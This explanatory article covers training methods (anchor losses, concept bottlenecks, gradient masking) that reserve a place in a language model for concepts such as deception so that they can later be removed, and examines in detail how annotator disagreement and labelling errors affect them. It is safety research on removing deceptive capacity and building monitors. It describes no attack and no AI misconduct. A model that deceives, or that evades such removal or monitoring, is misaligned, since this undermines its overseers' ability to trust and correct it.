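# Labelling abstract concepts in text to shape a model's internal representations

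## Why red is easier to label than deception or harm

Representation shaping is a way of training a neural network so that a chosen concept ends up in a known place inside it. A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, processes text in a series of layers. Each layer encodes the text as a long list of numbers, called the model's representation of the text at that layer. Ordinary training adjusts the model to improve its output, without specifying which numbers will carry which concept. Representation shaping adds a second training signal that influences the representation itself or which of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal weights) hold the concept.

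A concept label records that a concept is present in a text. The annotator who assigns it can be a person or another model. Researchers have tested methods that use these labels mostly on concepts that are easy to label, such as the colour red. Annotators disagree about deception and harmfulness, which matter far more for safety.

### A place reserved for deception

A developer who wants to remove a language model's capacity to deceive before releasing it could train the model first, then find the parts of its representation that become active when it deceives and switch them off. Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher who developed one of the shaping methods, explains why this is difficult in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026). A trained model may have several representations of the same concept, each active in a different context, or one that overlaps with unrelated concepts.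 Even after switching off every part they found, the developer cannot tell whether they missed any.

In shaping, the developer reserves one direction in the model's representation before training starts. During training, an extra term pulls passages labelled as deceptive toward that direction, while unlabelled passages settle wherever the main task puts them. Afterwards, the developer can subtract whatever lies along the direction each time the model runs, which is reversible, or set to zero the weights that write to it and read from it, which is permanent. Permanence matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone who downloads them could remove a filter that works only at run time. Zeroing the weights also demands more of the training, which has to keep other concepts off the reserved direction so that they aren't damaged too.

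The labels in this procedure affect where a model represents deception without discouraging the model from representing it. Fraser expects that fixing the location will, if anything, make the concept easier to learn. A developer might want a model that can still recognise deception in other people's messages but can no longer deceive. Fraser's grant proposal *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, posted in 2026 on the funding site Manifund, includes a test of this idea with colours, in which a model can no longer complete an equation such as red + blue = purple but can still mark one as true or false.

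All of this depends on the labels. If the passages labelled as deceptive are mostly sarcasm and fiction, the developer will find sarcasm and fiction in the place reserved for deception, and will delete them.

### How the colour experiments made labels

The method's first thorough test used colours instead of text. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small autoencoders, which are networks that squeeze an input down to a few numbers and then rebuild it. The inputs were colours written as RGB values, that is, amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The main concept to place was "red". No person looked at the colours to label them. A formula took the three values and returned the probability that a colour would get the label:

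p = 0.08 × [r × (1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

For pure red (1, 0, 0), the bracket equals 1, so p is 0.08. Orange (1, 0.5, 0) has full red and half green, so its bracket is 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. Raising that to the eighth power gives about 0.10, so p is about 0.008, or one in 125. Cyan (0, 1, 1) contains no red, so its bracket is 0 and it never gets the label.

With the exponent, orange gets the label a tenth as often as pure red, rather than three quarters as often. Some of the formula's results are a little odd, but it always gives the same colour the same probability. A red at half brightness (0.5, 0, 0) and a full yellow (1, 1, 0) both have a bracket of 0.5 and therefore the same probability, about 0.03%, though few people would call the yellow red.

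The program then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns the label if that number is smaller than the probability p. It picks a new number each time a colour comes up in training, so the same shade may have the label in one batch but not the next. Each run went through 96,064 samples from a grid of 512 colours, so pure red came up about 188 times and got its label about 15 times. Fraser's code notebook for one of the main experiments, *Experiment 2.4.1*, lists an average of 82 red labels per run, which is less than 0.1% of the samples. The count ranged from 64 to 104 across 60 runs. Roughly four in five of the red labels therefore went to shades other than pure red.

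The labelling was deliberately sloppy. An earlier notebook, *Experiment 1.7*, uses a version of the formula with an exponent of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, so that pure red got its label half the time and orange about 3% of the time. Fraser reasons there that a language model would train on something like internet text, and that automatic sentiment analysis could label the text for attributes such as "malicious" or "honest", but would make mistakes. The random draw simulates those mistakes. It imitates one inconsistent annotator fairly well, but it poorly imitates two annotators who disagree about what the word means, because every draw uses the same formula.

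In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (2025), the forum post that reported those early runs, Fraser listed the need for labels among the limitations and conceded that identifying "abstract concepts like 'deception' or 'harmfulness' is more subjective and challenging". Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and recommended the project to a funder, commented on Manifund that he was wary of going straight to anything as abstract as deception. Fraser replied that the work on natural language would start with sentiment, formality and refusal.

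### Colour and text compared

Red is easier to label than deception because three numbers specify a colour completely, and a rule stated in those numbers can classify every colour as red or not. Nobody has a formula that calculates how deceptive an email is from its characters. A trained classifier can score the email, but its scores depend on labels that somebody supplied earlier.

The similarity between colours can also be measured. Fraser and Wielopolski calculated a similarity score from hue, saturation and brightness, and used it to predict how much suppressing red should affect each of the other colours. They predicted a large effect on orange and none on lime, and could then compare the predictions with the results. A developer removing deception can't run the same check, because there is no established measure of how far a white lie is from fraud, or how far either is from a misleading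 omission or a novel with a lying narrator. If the model becomes worse at writing fiction after the removal, the developer can't tell whether this is an expected effect of fiction's similarity to deception or a sign that the labels were bad.

Whether a sentence is deceptive or harmful also depends on its context, whereas orange has the same RGB values in every batch. "The meeting has moved to Thursday" is honest from a colleague who has checked the calendar and deceptive from one who wants a rival to miss it. A sentence about what dose of a medicine is dangerous belongs in a nursing manual but may do great damage in a reply to someone in despair. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess the context, and two annotators may guess differently.

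A label for deception can also cover much more text than the deception itself. A colour is a single item, so its label applies to all of it. In text, the deception may sit in one clause of a long email, and an annotator who labels the email also labels the greeting and the signature. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest starting with labels for whole passages, taken from information about the source or from automatic labelling, and applying a weak pull to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in a labelled passage. Fraser's later experiments, described on Manifund, have a smaller version of this problem, because the label applies to a whole colour equation without showing which term made it red. But red is still one term in a line of about five, while a false impression that a writer builds up over three paragraphs, by stressing some facts and leaving out others, may have no single location.

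Rarity is almost no problem in the colour experiments, because the program can produce pure red on demand and the formula sets the odds for every other shade. For text, someone has to find the examples. If 2% of the passages in a collection are deceptive, annotators must read about 4,100 to get 82 positive labels, the number in an average colour run. If only 0.1% are deceptive, they must read 82,000. Even 82 labels may not be enough, because Fraser and Wielopolski expect that the labelled share might have to rise as concepts become more complex.

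The remaining difference is that "harmful" expresses a value judgment, whereas a person can agree that a thing is red without approving or disapproving of it. People who disagree about whether something is harmful may be unable to settle the question by measuring more carefully.

### People disagree about colours too

Even so, people do not always agree on what to call a colour. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) asked 31 English speakers to give one name for each of 30 colour samples, and got 94 different terms. Agreement was high for the samples the researchers had picked as good examples of basic colours, and uneven for the rest. Brown and Lindsey then explained that the names were meant to let a partner pick out the samples, and repeated the exercise. This time the speakers used 120 terms, and overall agreement did not noticeably improve.

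People were not fully consistent with themselves either. When players received their own earlier terms and had to find the matching samples, they did worse than their naming predicted, possibly because they had forgotten exactly which samples they had called green. But people can understand each other well even when they name colours differently. Speakers used 19 different terms for a group of samples around teal, and their partners still chose suitable samples.

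*Delving Deeper Into Color Space* (Jraissati and Douven, 2018) collected names for 1,332 colours from 1,177 English speakers. It describes colour categories as graded, which is the usual pattern: people agree most about a colour's best examples, and agreement tapers off away from them. Fraser's formula has much the same shape, peaking at pure red and falling steeply through orange.

Red was easier to label in the colour experiments because Fraser and Wielopolski could define it by a rule, without considering how English speakers use the word. They make no claim about how people perceive colour. The rule gives each shade a probability of being labelled red. To check the trained models, the code in *Experiment 2.4.1* drops the random draw of labels and counts a colour as red only if its score is exactly 1. A developer can also define deception, but only in words such as "misleading" or "intends",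 which annotators then have to interpret.

### Why harmfulness and deception are hard in different ways

Labelling a text as harmful requires a value judgement. Suppose two annotators read a passage that explains how to open a common lock without its key. They may agree on every fact, including that the method works, that locksmiths teach it, and that some readers will be burglars. One still flags the passage and the other does not, because they weigh the risk of burglary against the benefit to locked-out tenants differently. Learning more facts about the passage may not resolve their disagreement. Some other disputes about harm are factual, such as whether a method works.

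Deception depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Suppose a seller writes that a car has never been in an accident when it has. Two annotators with the same values may still label this differently if one assumes the seller knew about the crash and the other assumes he did not. A single extra fact, such as a repair invoice with the seller's name on it, could settle the disagreement, but the text does not contain it. Whether the statement is true does not settle the label, since a seller can be honestly mistaken, or can mislead with a true remark about last year's inspection.

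A developer who wants better harm labels has to decide whose judgement counts and how to write it down. For deception labels, it would help more to collect evidence of what speakers knew when they wrote. If the speaker is a language model, it is much less clear what would count as such evidence.

Many of the words that developers would like to label both describe and judge. "Malicious", one of the attributes Fraser had in mind for internet text, attributes an intention and condemns it. Even "deception" carries some judgement. Someone who considers a bluff at poker fair play may hesitate to call it deceptive, even though everyone at the table knows what the player wants the others to believe.

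### Measuring agreement when the concept is rare

The plain percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of how far annotators agree, because a rare concept inflates it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

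Suppose two annotators check 1,000 passages for deception. Each flags 20, and 10 passages appear on both lists. The annotators agree on 980 passages, the 10 that both flagged and the 970 that neither did, so raw agreement is 98%. They disagree on the 20 that only one of them flagged.

Chance agreement is also very high. If two annotators each flagged 2% of the passages at random, the probability that both would flag a given passage is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that neither would is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. They would therefore agree by chance on 96.08% of passages. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), which is about 0.49.

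Nearly all of the 98% agreement comes from passages that neither annotator flagged. A third annotator who flagged nothing would also agree with the first on 98% of passages, with a kappa of 0. If the concept were common and each annotator flagged 500 of the 1,000 passages, the same 20 mismatches would still give 98% raw agreement, but kappa would be 0.96.

Representation shaping depends mostly on the flagged passages, because the extra training term pulls those passages toward the reserved place. If two developers each hired one of these annotators, they would share only half of their deceptive examples. We can't tell from kappa why the other half differ. One annotator may have been tired, or the two may mean different things by "deception".

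## How labels and disagreement act on a representation

When two annotators label different passages, the effect on the model depends on how its training uses the labels. A label can move a representation toward a reserved direction, set a target for a named unit inside the model, or determine which parameters learn from a text.

### The anchor loss

Fraser and Wielopolski scale every representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters. Call the scaled representation z and the reserved direction, also of length 1, v. They call v an anchor, because they fix it before training starts. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, and to the usual loss they add

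anchor loss = 1 − z·v

Here z·v is the cosine of the angle between the representation z and the anchor v. The anchor loss is 0 when z points along v, 1 when it is at right angles to v, and 2 when it points the opposite way. Reducing the loss rotates z toward v.

The label works as a switch. Write ℓ = 1 for a text with the label and ℓ = 0 for a text without it:

total loss = task loss + separation loss + ℓ × λ × (1 − z·v)

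The number λ sets the strength of the pull. The last term is zero for an unlabelled text. The separation loss applies to every text and keeps representations from bunching together. It raises the cosine between each pair of representations to the hundredth power, so a pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds about 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing.

A developer who plans to delete the anchor direction also needs a term that keeps other concepts away from it. One that Fraser and Wielopolski use is μ × max(0, z·v), which penalises any representation within 90 degrees of the anchor, whether or not the text has a label. They found no fixed weights for these terms that worked well, so they began training with strong repulsion to clear the reserved space and then shifted the weight to attraction.

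### The concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, the model has to predict the labels and then base its answer on those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. One part of the network, g, turns an x-ray x into scores for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Another part, f, turns those scores into a grade. The training loss is

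loss = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σ L(g_j(x), c_j)

where y is the correct grade, c_j is the label for concept j, and L measures how far a prediction is from its target. The sum runs over the concepts. Since f receives only the concept scores, a radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score, and the grade changes accordingly. If λ is small, the scores can drift away from the labels wherever that improves the grade.

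Ten concepts may be enough for a knee, but no list covers everything in a text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore built a bottleneck with extra channels into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the model produces its output, the bottleneck splits the representation into three parts:

representation = Σ k_i K_i + unlabelled concepts + remainder

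The score k_i is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether labelled concept i is present, and K_i is a direction the model learns for that concept. A developer can set the score for deception to 0, but information about deception may still reach the output through the other two parts. Madsen and colleagues add a loss that discourages the unlabelled concepts from duplicating the labelled ones.

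Information can also leak the other way, when training on the main task adds extra content to the labelled scores. One way to limit this is to replace the model's own scores with the true labels at the start of training, and then less and less often.

### Gradient masking

A gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss on a given text. In ordinary training every text can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of those changes, depending on the text. At a chosen layer they replace each activation a with

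m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where m is 1 or 0, and "stop" passes the value of a forward but lets no gradient back through it. The result equals a in either case, so the mask does not alter the model's output on the text. It only alters which parameters learn from it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) mask the parameters' gradients directly. They reserve a small set of parameters (in one experiment, about 3% of the internal units in each layer) for the knowledge they want to remove, and sort the training texts into three groups.

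| Group | Parameters that learn from the text |
|---|---|
| Flagged as containing the target knowledge | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently judged free of it | Only the others; the reserved ones are at zero while the model reads the text |
| Unlabelled | All of them |

After training, the reserved parameters are set to zero. Texts that a classifier is unsure about belong in the unlabelled group, so a disputed text doesn't have to be labelled positive or negative.

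### From disagreement to expected pull

Suppose a developer has a pool of annotators and sends each text to one of them at random. The label rate p(x) is the share of the pool who would flag text x. The label ℓ is then 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise, and the expected anchor term is

E[ℓ × λ × (1 − z·v)] = p(x) × λ × (1 − z·v)

The expected pull is therefore proportional to the label rate.

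Say that ten annotators check three texts for deception. Nine flag an advert that hides a car's crash, four flag a job reference that leaves out a dismissal, and one flags a short story with a lying narrator. The average strength of the pull, as a fraction of λ, depends on how the developer combines their answers:

| Text | Flagged by | One random annotator | Majority vote | Any annotator | Soft label |
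|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Job reference | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Short story | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

If a single flag is enough, the short story gets as strong a pull as the advert. A majority vote labels the advert 1 and the other two texts 0, so the job reference has no more effect than the short story, although four times as many people flagged it.

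Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to clean up noisy labels in a second task, identifying birds. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. This removes stray mistakes, but also any real differences between individual crows.

A soft label multiplies the pull by the label rate, which gives the same average pull as using a random annotator's label but without the variance. With a random annotator, the job reference gets the full pull 40% of the time and none the rest of the time, a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the three texts are equally common, the total variance of the labels is about 0.25. Soft labels remove the 0.14 that comes from the choice of annotator and leave the 0.11 that comes from real differences in label rate.

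The same reasoning appears in research on knowledge distillation, where a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues (2021) with observing that training on true probabilities has lower variance than training on single labels. In practice the probabilities are estimates, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between variance and bias. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of a label rate. If the true rate for the job reference is 0.4, another ten annotators could easily give 0.3 or 0.5.

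A pull proportional to the label rate does not put the representation at a proportional distance from the anchor. Suppose the main task would leave each text at right angles to the anchor, and resists being overruled with a pull of strength 1. The representation then settles where the two pulls balance:

z·v = λp / √(1 + λ²p²)

The advert, job reference and short story settle at cosines of 0.67, 0.37 and 0.10 with λ = 1, and at 0.98, 0.89 and 0.45 with λ = 5. A strong pull therefore hides much of the disagreement, even with soft labels.

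A bottleneck responds differently because positive labels raise its score and negative labels lower it. Its usual loss for yes-or-no concepts is the cross-entropy, −[ℓ log k + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − k)], where k is the model's score. Averaged over random annotators, this loss is lowest when k = p(x). A well-trained bottleneck would therefore score the three texts at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, without needing another loss to limit the scores.

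With gradient masking, disagreement determines how much the ordinary parameters learn. If unflagged texts go into the unlabelled group, the job reference updates only the reserved parameters 40% of the time and the whole model the other 60%. Some of what the model learns from it can then remain after the reserved parameters are removed. The share that remains may be smaller than 60%, since Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled texts on the target topic still mostly update the reserved parameters.

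### One label per passage

In the colour experiments, the averaging happens almost automatically, because the program draws a new label each time a colour comes up. Pure red gets about 15 labels in a run, and that number typically varies by only about four, so the total pull on it is fairly close to its expected value.

A language model may see a given passage only once, with a single label assigned beforehand. In that case, the label exerts either its full pull on the representation of the job reference or none. Showing the model the passage again doesn't help if the stored label stays the same. A developer who has kept all ten annotations can randomly pick one each time the passage is shown, or use the soft label.

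With single labels, any averaging has to happen across similar passages. The model processes these passages with shared parameters, so a change that rotates the representation of one job reference toward the anchor tends to rotate those of similar references too. If the label rate is 0.4, the share of similar references with a label will typically fall within 0.1 of that rate among 25 references, and within 0.05 among 100. An unusual kind of deception benefits little from this averaging because the data contains few similar passages.

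The averaging also relies on different annotators labelling similar passages. If one person labels all the job references and another labels all the adverts, the model learns the first person's view of references and the second person's view of adverts. If the first person labels more references, the model learns that person's view more precisely.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose for now that each text has a correct label, and that an annotator who makes random errors flags 90% of deceptive texts and 1% of honest ones, whatever the honest texts are about. The expected pull is then 0.9λ on a deceptive text and 0.01λ on an honest one. Even honest texts drift slightly toward the anchor, but the pull on deceptive texts is 90 times as strong.

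The repulsion term can cancel that drift. For a representation within 90 degrees of the anchor, the net pull toward it is

λ × p(x) − μ

so μ/λ acts as a threshold on the label rate. With μ/λ = 0.02, the pull on honest texts becomes negative and that on deceptive texts barely changes. The threshold applies to disputed texts as well. At μ/λ = 0.5, training would push the job reference away from the anchor, much as if the developer had taken a majority vote.

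Systematic errors follow some feature of the text. Suppose annotators flag 60% of sarcastic remarks as deceptive because the remarks are literally false. Sarcasm then has an expected pull of 0.6λ, two thirds of the pull on real deception. Repulsion strong enough to cancel this pull would also push away any deceptive text that fewer than 60% of annotators recognise. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not correct the error, because the average would only get closer to 0.6.

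Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* shows that machine learning in general can tolerate labels with low agreement if the disagreement looks like random noise, but a model learns patterned disagreement just as it learns real patterns. Patterned disagreement also makes results look better than they are when the same annotators label the test set. For example, if annotators label sarcasm as deception, a model that learns to do the same scores well.

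The wrong labels in the colour experiments were a mild case of systematic error. Redder colours were more likely to be mislabelled, so most of the wrong labels fell on shades close to pure red and pulled them toward the anchor, which is roughly where they belonged. An annotator's mistakes about deception may fall on texts that are not close to deceptive.

### When the concept is rare

A small error rate can produce mostly wrong labels when the concept is rare. Suppose 0.1% of passages are deceptive, and a labeller catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million passages:

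| | Passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not deceptive | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged passages, about 8%, are deceptive. For half of the flags to be correct, the labeller could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of the honest passages.

The harm from the other 92% depends on where they fall. If they are spread evenly, each honest passage has only a 1% chance of getting a label, and the wrong pulls are scattered across every subject in the data. But suppose sarcasm makes up 1% of the collection, or 10,000 passages, and nearly all the wrong flags fall on it. Sarcastic passages would then be as likely as deceptive ones to get a label, and there would be ten times as many of them, so the anchor would mostly represent sarcasm. The percentages of correct and incorrect flags are the same in both cases.

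A second check helps with the first case. Suppose another labeller with the same error rates reviews the 10,890 flagged passages. If its mistakes are independent of the first labeller's, it keeps 810 deceptive passages and about 100 honest ones, so 89% of the remaining labels are correct. If it misreads sarcasm in the same way as the first labeller, it keeps nearly all the wrongly flagged passages.

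Real classifiers have the same problem. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it removes more than 8% of the training data.

Flipping labels at random in both directions is especially damaging to rare concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped labels this way on bird photographs. If a concept is present in 2% of photographs, flipping 40% of its labels marks it as present in about 40% of them (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4), and almost all of those "present" labels are wrong. At that level of noise, most concepts in their data were labelled present about equally often, which they suggest may make rare but informative concepts harder to learn.

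### A label that covers a whole passage

A language model has a separate representation for each token, so a developer who has labelled a passage still has to choose which tokens the anchor loss applies to. The simplest choice is to average the loss over all of them. If a 200-token email contains a ten-token lie, 95% of the tokens being pulled are then outside the lie. In the rare-concept example, only 8% of flagged passages are deceptive, so if each of those had the same proportion of lying tokens as the email, only about 0.4% of the pulled tokens would be part of a lie.

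Some of those tokens come too early in the text to reflect the concept. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's representation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A greeting at the top of a deceptive email therefore has the same representation as that greeting at the top of an honest one, and pulling one toward the anchor also pulls the other.

It is less clear how to label the tokens after the lie. By the end of the sentence, the model may have combined the claim with earlier text, so the full stop might be a better place for the concept than any word in the lie. The developer usually doesn't know which token is best, and can let training determine it.

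Fraser's experiments with colour equations do this with mellowmax, a function that Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for a different purpose. It combines n values into one:

mellowmax = (1/ω) × log[(1/n) × Σ exp(ω x_i)]

When ω is close to 0, the result is close to the ordinary average. As ω becomes large and positive it approaches the largest value, and as ω becomes large and negative it approaches the smallest. In training, each token receives a share of the pull equal to

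exp(ω x_i) / Σ exp(ω x_j)

where x_i is the anchor loss of token i. A negative ω gives the largest share to the token that is already closest to the anchor.

If the five tokens in the equation "red + blue = purple" have anchor losses of 0.4, 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, plain averaging gives each token 20% of the pull. With ω = −5, "red" gets about 81%, "purple" 7%, and each of the others 4%.

Early in training, all the tokens are about equally far from the anchor, so their shares are nearly equal. A token that happens to move closer gets a larger share, which moves it closer still. This feedback can settle on the wrong token. If many of the labelled emails come from one dishonest sender, the signature may reach the anchor first because it is the same every time, while the lies vary. Mellowmax also can't filter out a bad label, because the shares always add up to 100% and a wrongly flagged passage therefore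 pulls some token toward the anchor whatever it contains.

Choosing ω also involves a guess about the concept. A strongly negative value suits a lie in a single clause better than a false impression built up over three paragraphs, unless the model sums up that impression at some later token.

Madsen and colleagues handle the problem differently in their bottleneck. Their labels apply to chunks of text, and they calculate the probability that a concept appears at least once in a chunk:

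k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

Here k_t is the score for token t, and Π means multiplying the terms together. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, so the product covers only those. One token with a score of 0.9 is enough to give the chunk a score of 0.9. But 200 tokens with scores of 0.01 give it a score of 0.87, so the formula does not guarantee that the model will find a specific location for the concept.

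### An unlabelled passage is not a negative example

A passage may lack a label because it does not contain the concept, because the annotator missed the concept, or because nobody checked. In the colour experiments, even pure red lacks its label 92% of the time. A program that treated every unlabelled colour as "not red" would count pure red as not red about 173 times in each run, and as red 15 times.

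Statisticians study this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls treating every unlabelled example as negative the "naive" method. There is a simple correction if every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label. As *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, the probability that a text is positive is then

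P(positive | x) = P(labelled | x) / c

Suppose annotators check a random 5% of a collection and flag every deceptive passage they see. If a model predicts that a certain kind of passage has a 4% chance of being flagged, such a passage has a 0.04 / 0.05 = 80% chance of being deceptive.

The correction requires knowing c, and the labels alone are not enough to determine it. If 0.1% of passages are labelled as deceptive, deception may be present in 0.1% of passages and always labelled, or present in 2% and labelled one time in 20. The chance of a label may also vary from case to case. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes a bias in which positive examples that resemble negative ones are less likely to be labelled. Annotators who catch blatant lies but miss careful omissions would produce this bias, and dividing by a single c would then make the probabilities for omissions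 too low.

The anchor loss alone avoids the mistake of treating unlabelled texts as negative examples, because those texts add nothing to it. The repulsion term partly reintroduces this mistake, because it pushes away every text near the anchor, including deceptive texts that nobody labelled. Only the pull from similar labelled passages counteracts that push.

The bottleneck in Steerling-8B is more exposed to missing labels. An automatic system called Atlas supplies the labels, which *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes as positive-only, with everything else "unknown" rather than "negative". But the cross-entropy loss has a term for ℓ = 0, which lowers the concept's score at every token the term covers in an unlabelled chunk. If Atlas labels only a random half of the deceptive chunks, the loss is lowest when the model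 gives a clearly deceptive chunk a score of 0.5. Such chunks would still rank above honest ones, but a monitor that raised an alarm only at scores above 0.5 could miss them.

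## The view that there is one right label to recover

One way to deal with disagreement between annotators is to treat it as error. On this view, each text has one correct label, which annotators report imperfectly, and the developer should work out that label before training the model.

Some kinds of labelling fit the view very well. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) wanted to train a classifier to recognise cancer in medical images. A biopsy can usually show whether a lesion is malignant, but it is expensive and risky, so they relied on several radiologists' opinions, which often differed. A lesion is either malignant or not, so if four radiologists in ten call it malignant, some of the ten are wrong.

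No independent test can settle whether a text is harmful, but a developer still has reasons to want a single label. A monitor must either flag a text or not. Suppose a strict reviewer would flag every guide to opening locks and a lenient one would flag none. A model trained on a mixture of their labels may flag only the guides that resemble those the strict reviewer labelled, which neither reviewer wanted. Many disagreements may also have little to do with opinion. Annotators misread a negation, lose concentration or click the wrong button, and developers don't want a model to learn these mistakes.

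A developer can also decide what counts as harmful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, point out that social media companies need labels that follow their own content policies. These policies can be very detailed (Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages), and moderators have to apply them even when they find a rule too strict.

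A developer who takes this view can use statistics to infer the right labels from imperfect ones, or write clearer rules so that annotators make fewer errors.

### Majority vote

The simplest statistical remedy is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With nine such annotators, it is right 98% of the time.

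In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used majority votes to test a tool that checks chatbot conversations for harmful content. Three annotators labelled each of 1,725 pairs of a user's prompt and a model's response. The researchers kept the majority label and dropped any item on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was one of the options. They then had GPT-4 label the same data and inspected the items where its label differed from the majority label.

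Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight. Raykar and colleagues describe a panel with one expert and several novices, where the expert is outvoted if the novices all make the same mistake. Voting can also catch less than a single annotator would when most annotators miss what they are looking for. If each annotator recognises only 40% of misleading omissions, a majority vote of three catches 35%.

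### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Giving more weight to reliable annotators would be better, but identifying them seems to require the correct labels. Dawid and Skene solved this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, where several doctors had questioned the same patients and nobody knew the true answers. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the doctors' error rates.

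For a yes-or-no label, two numbers describe each annotator. Sensitivity is the share of harmful texts that the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that the annotator leaves unflagged. In the version that Raykar and colleagues describe, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Use the share of annotators who flagged each text as a first guess at the probability that it is harmful.
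2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and calculate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity from them, along with the overall share of harmful texts.
3. Treat those numbers as correct, and recalculate the probability for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, each text counts in proportion to its current probability. Suppose four texts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of being harmful, which gives an expected total of 2 harmful texts. An annotator who flagged the first two gets a sensitivity of (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. One who flagged the first and third gets (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6.

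Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of texts are harmful, and that annotator A flags a text but annotators B and C do not. A has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9.

| | If the text is harmful | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all texts | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A flags it | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| B does not | 0.5 | 0.9 |
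| C does not | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0225 | 0.0146 |

The probability that the text is harmful is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0146), or about 0.61, although the majority did not flag it. A rarely flags harmless texts, so a flag from A is strong evidence of harm. B and C miss half of all harmful texts, so when they don't flag a text, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless. If only B had flagged the text, the probability would have been about 0.03.

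The method can also use biased annotators. When an annotator flags far too many texts, the ones they leave unflagged are still informative. But an annotator who flags 90% of harmful texts and 90% of harmless ones has no effect on the result.

A developer could use Dawid and Skene's probability of 0.61 as a soft label, so that the text gets 61% of the full pull toward the anchor. The text's label rate, which estimates the share of people who would flag it, is only 0.33 among these three annotators. Dawid and Skene's probability instead estimates how likely it is that flagging the text is correct. As more annotators label the text, the label rate settles at some value between 0 and 1, but the probability normally moves toward 0 or 1.

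Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, tried the method on the difficult task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. For each of 45 words, they collected up to 25 labels per sentence from crowd workers. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of these words, yet the method assigned a sense with high certainty to most of the sentences. Low agreement between two people therefore doesn't prove that a question has no answer. Annotators who share a bias will also agree on wrong answers, so high agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

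### When annotators make the same mistakes

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If C had copied B, C's answer should not count, and the probability would be 0.74 instead of 0.61. Raykar and colleagues concede that this independence assumption is not true in general, because nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer. They also assume that each radiologist is equally good at finding every kind of lesion, but note that some are better at certain kinds.

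Shared mistakes are a serious problem for concepts such as deception. If most annotators label sarcasm as deceptive, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right and lowers its estimate of the reliability of the few who label it correctly.

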